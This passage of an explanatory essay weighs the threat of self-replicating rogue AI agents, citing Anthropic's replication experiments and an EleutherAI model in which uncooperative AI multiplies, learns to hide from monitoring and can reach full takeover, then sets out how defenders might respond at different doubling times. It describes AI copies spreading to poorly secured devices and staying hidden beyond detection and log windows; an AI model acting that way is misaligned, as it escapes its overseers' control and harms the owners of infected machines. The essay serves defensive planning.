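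Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said people could invent endless plots if they didn't have to explain how the concept would become reality. That was a fair criticism of Amodei's essay. Anthropic tried to explain part of this with experiments it published a month later. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found them worrying even though the conditions were controlled, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. But the experiments are evidence of a more modest threat than the one Amodei described. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic expects replicating agents to spread slowly and to rely on poorly secured devices.

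*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, models AI work as a race between cooperative and uncooperative systems. People and cooperative AI accidentally create some uncooperative AI, a process EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative AI can then produce more of itself and get better at hiding, while developers improve their monitoring and fix the misbehavior they find. On the model's central path, about a quarter of all AI labor ends up uncooperative.

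That figure is a share of work, much of which could take place on developers' own machines, so it can't be converted into a number of rogue copies or a doubling time. Small changes to the model's assumptions also lead to a full takeover. The model's distinction between leakage and propagation is more useful. EleutherAI attributes almost all present misbehavior to leakage, which developers can reduce by changing how they build AI. Once uncooperative systems can reproduce without people, reducing leakage would no longer be enough.

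### Three regimes

Defenders need to prepare differently depending on how the doubling time compares with the delays they can achieve.

**Growth too fast for people.** If a population doubles in less than about three hours, a response that takes a day will fail, and if the doubling time is below 15 minutes, even an hour is too long. Owners then have to do most of the useful work beforehand by patching their machines, dividing their networks and installing software that isolates infected machines automatically. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents, which would act like white blood cells against hostile ones.

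Such agents could help against a population that doubles every hour, because they would work at about the same speed as the copies and could act on weekends. They would be too slow to help against a worm like Slammer, which could infect most of its victims while a defending agent was still examining one machine. Having owners install the agents in advance would also be safer than letting them enter computers without permission, as Welchia did.

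**Prepared institutions could keep up** with a population that doubles every few hours to every few days, if somebody notices it early. Most AI agents measured so far fall in this range. A response as fast as Hugging Face's, which took 58 hours, could contain a population that doubles every seven hours or more slowly. A response as slow as OpenAI's, which took 11.7 days, would be enough only if the population took at least 1.1 days to double. The Toronto worm at its average speed would meet that condition, but with little room for error.

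These comparisons assume that defenders can reach all the copies, as OpenAI could when it stopped its own tests. If the copies were on thousands of strangers' machines, several companies and governments would have to respond within the same window. Unless they had agreed on their roles beforehand, the population could grow faster than they could shut it down, even if each organization acted reasonably quickly by its own standards.

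A population of rogue agents that doubles every two weeks gives defenders 200 days to contain it, but some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400. If the copies stayed hidden that long, they would fill two million machines after about 293 days, long before anyone noticed. Deciding faster would help little, because a week's delay increases such a population by only 41 percent. A hidden population that doubles every two days would fill two million machines in six weeks, so defenders who first noticed it after 84 days would also be too late.

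Defenders therefore have to look for copies without waiting for an alarm, and they need some way to estimate how many they are missing. EleutherAI recommends testing old AI models again with new tools. If the new tools find a lot of misbehavior that the old ones missed, today's tests are probably missing some too. A hosting company could likewise run each new detector over the previous year's logs. But many companies keep logs for only 90 days, and a population that doubles every two weeks takes 93 days to reach 100 copies, so the record of the first copy would be gone by then.
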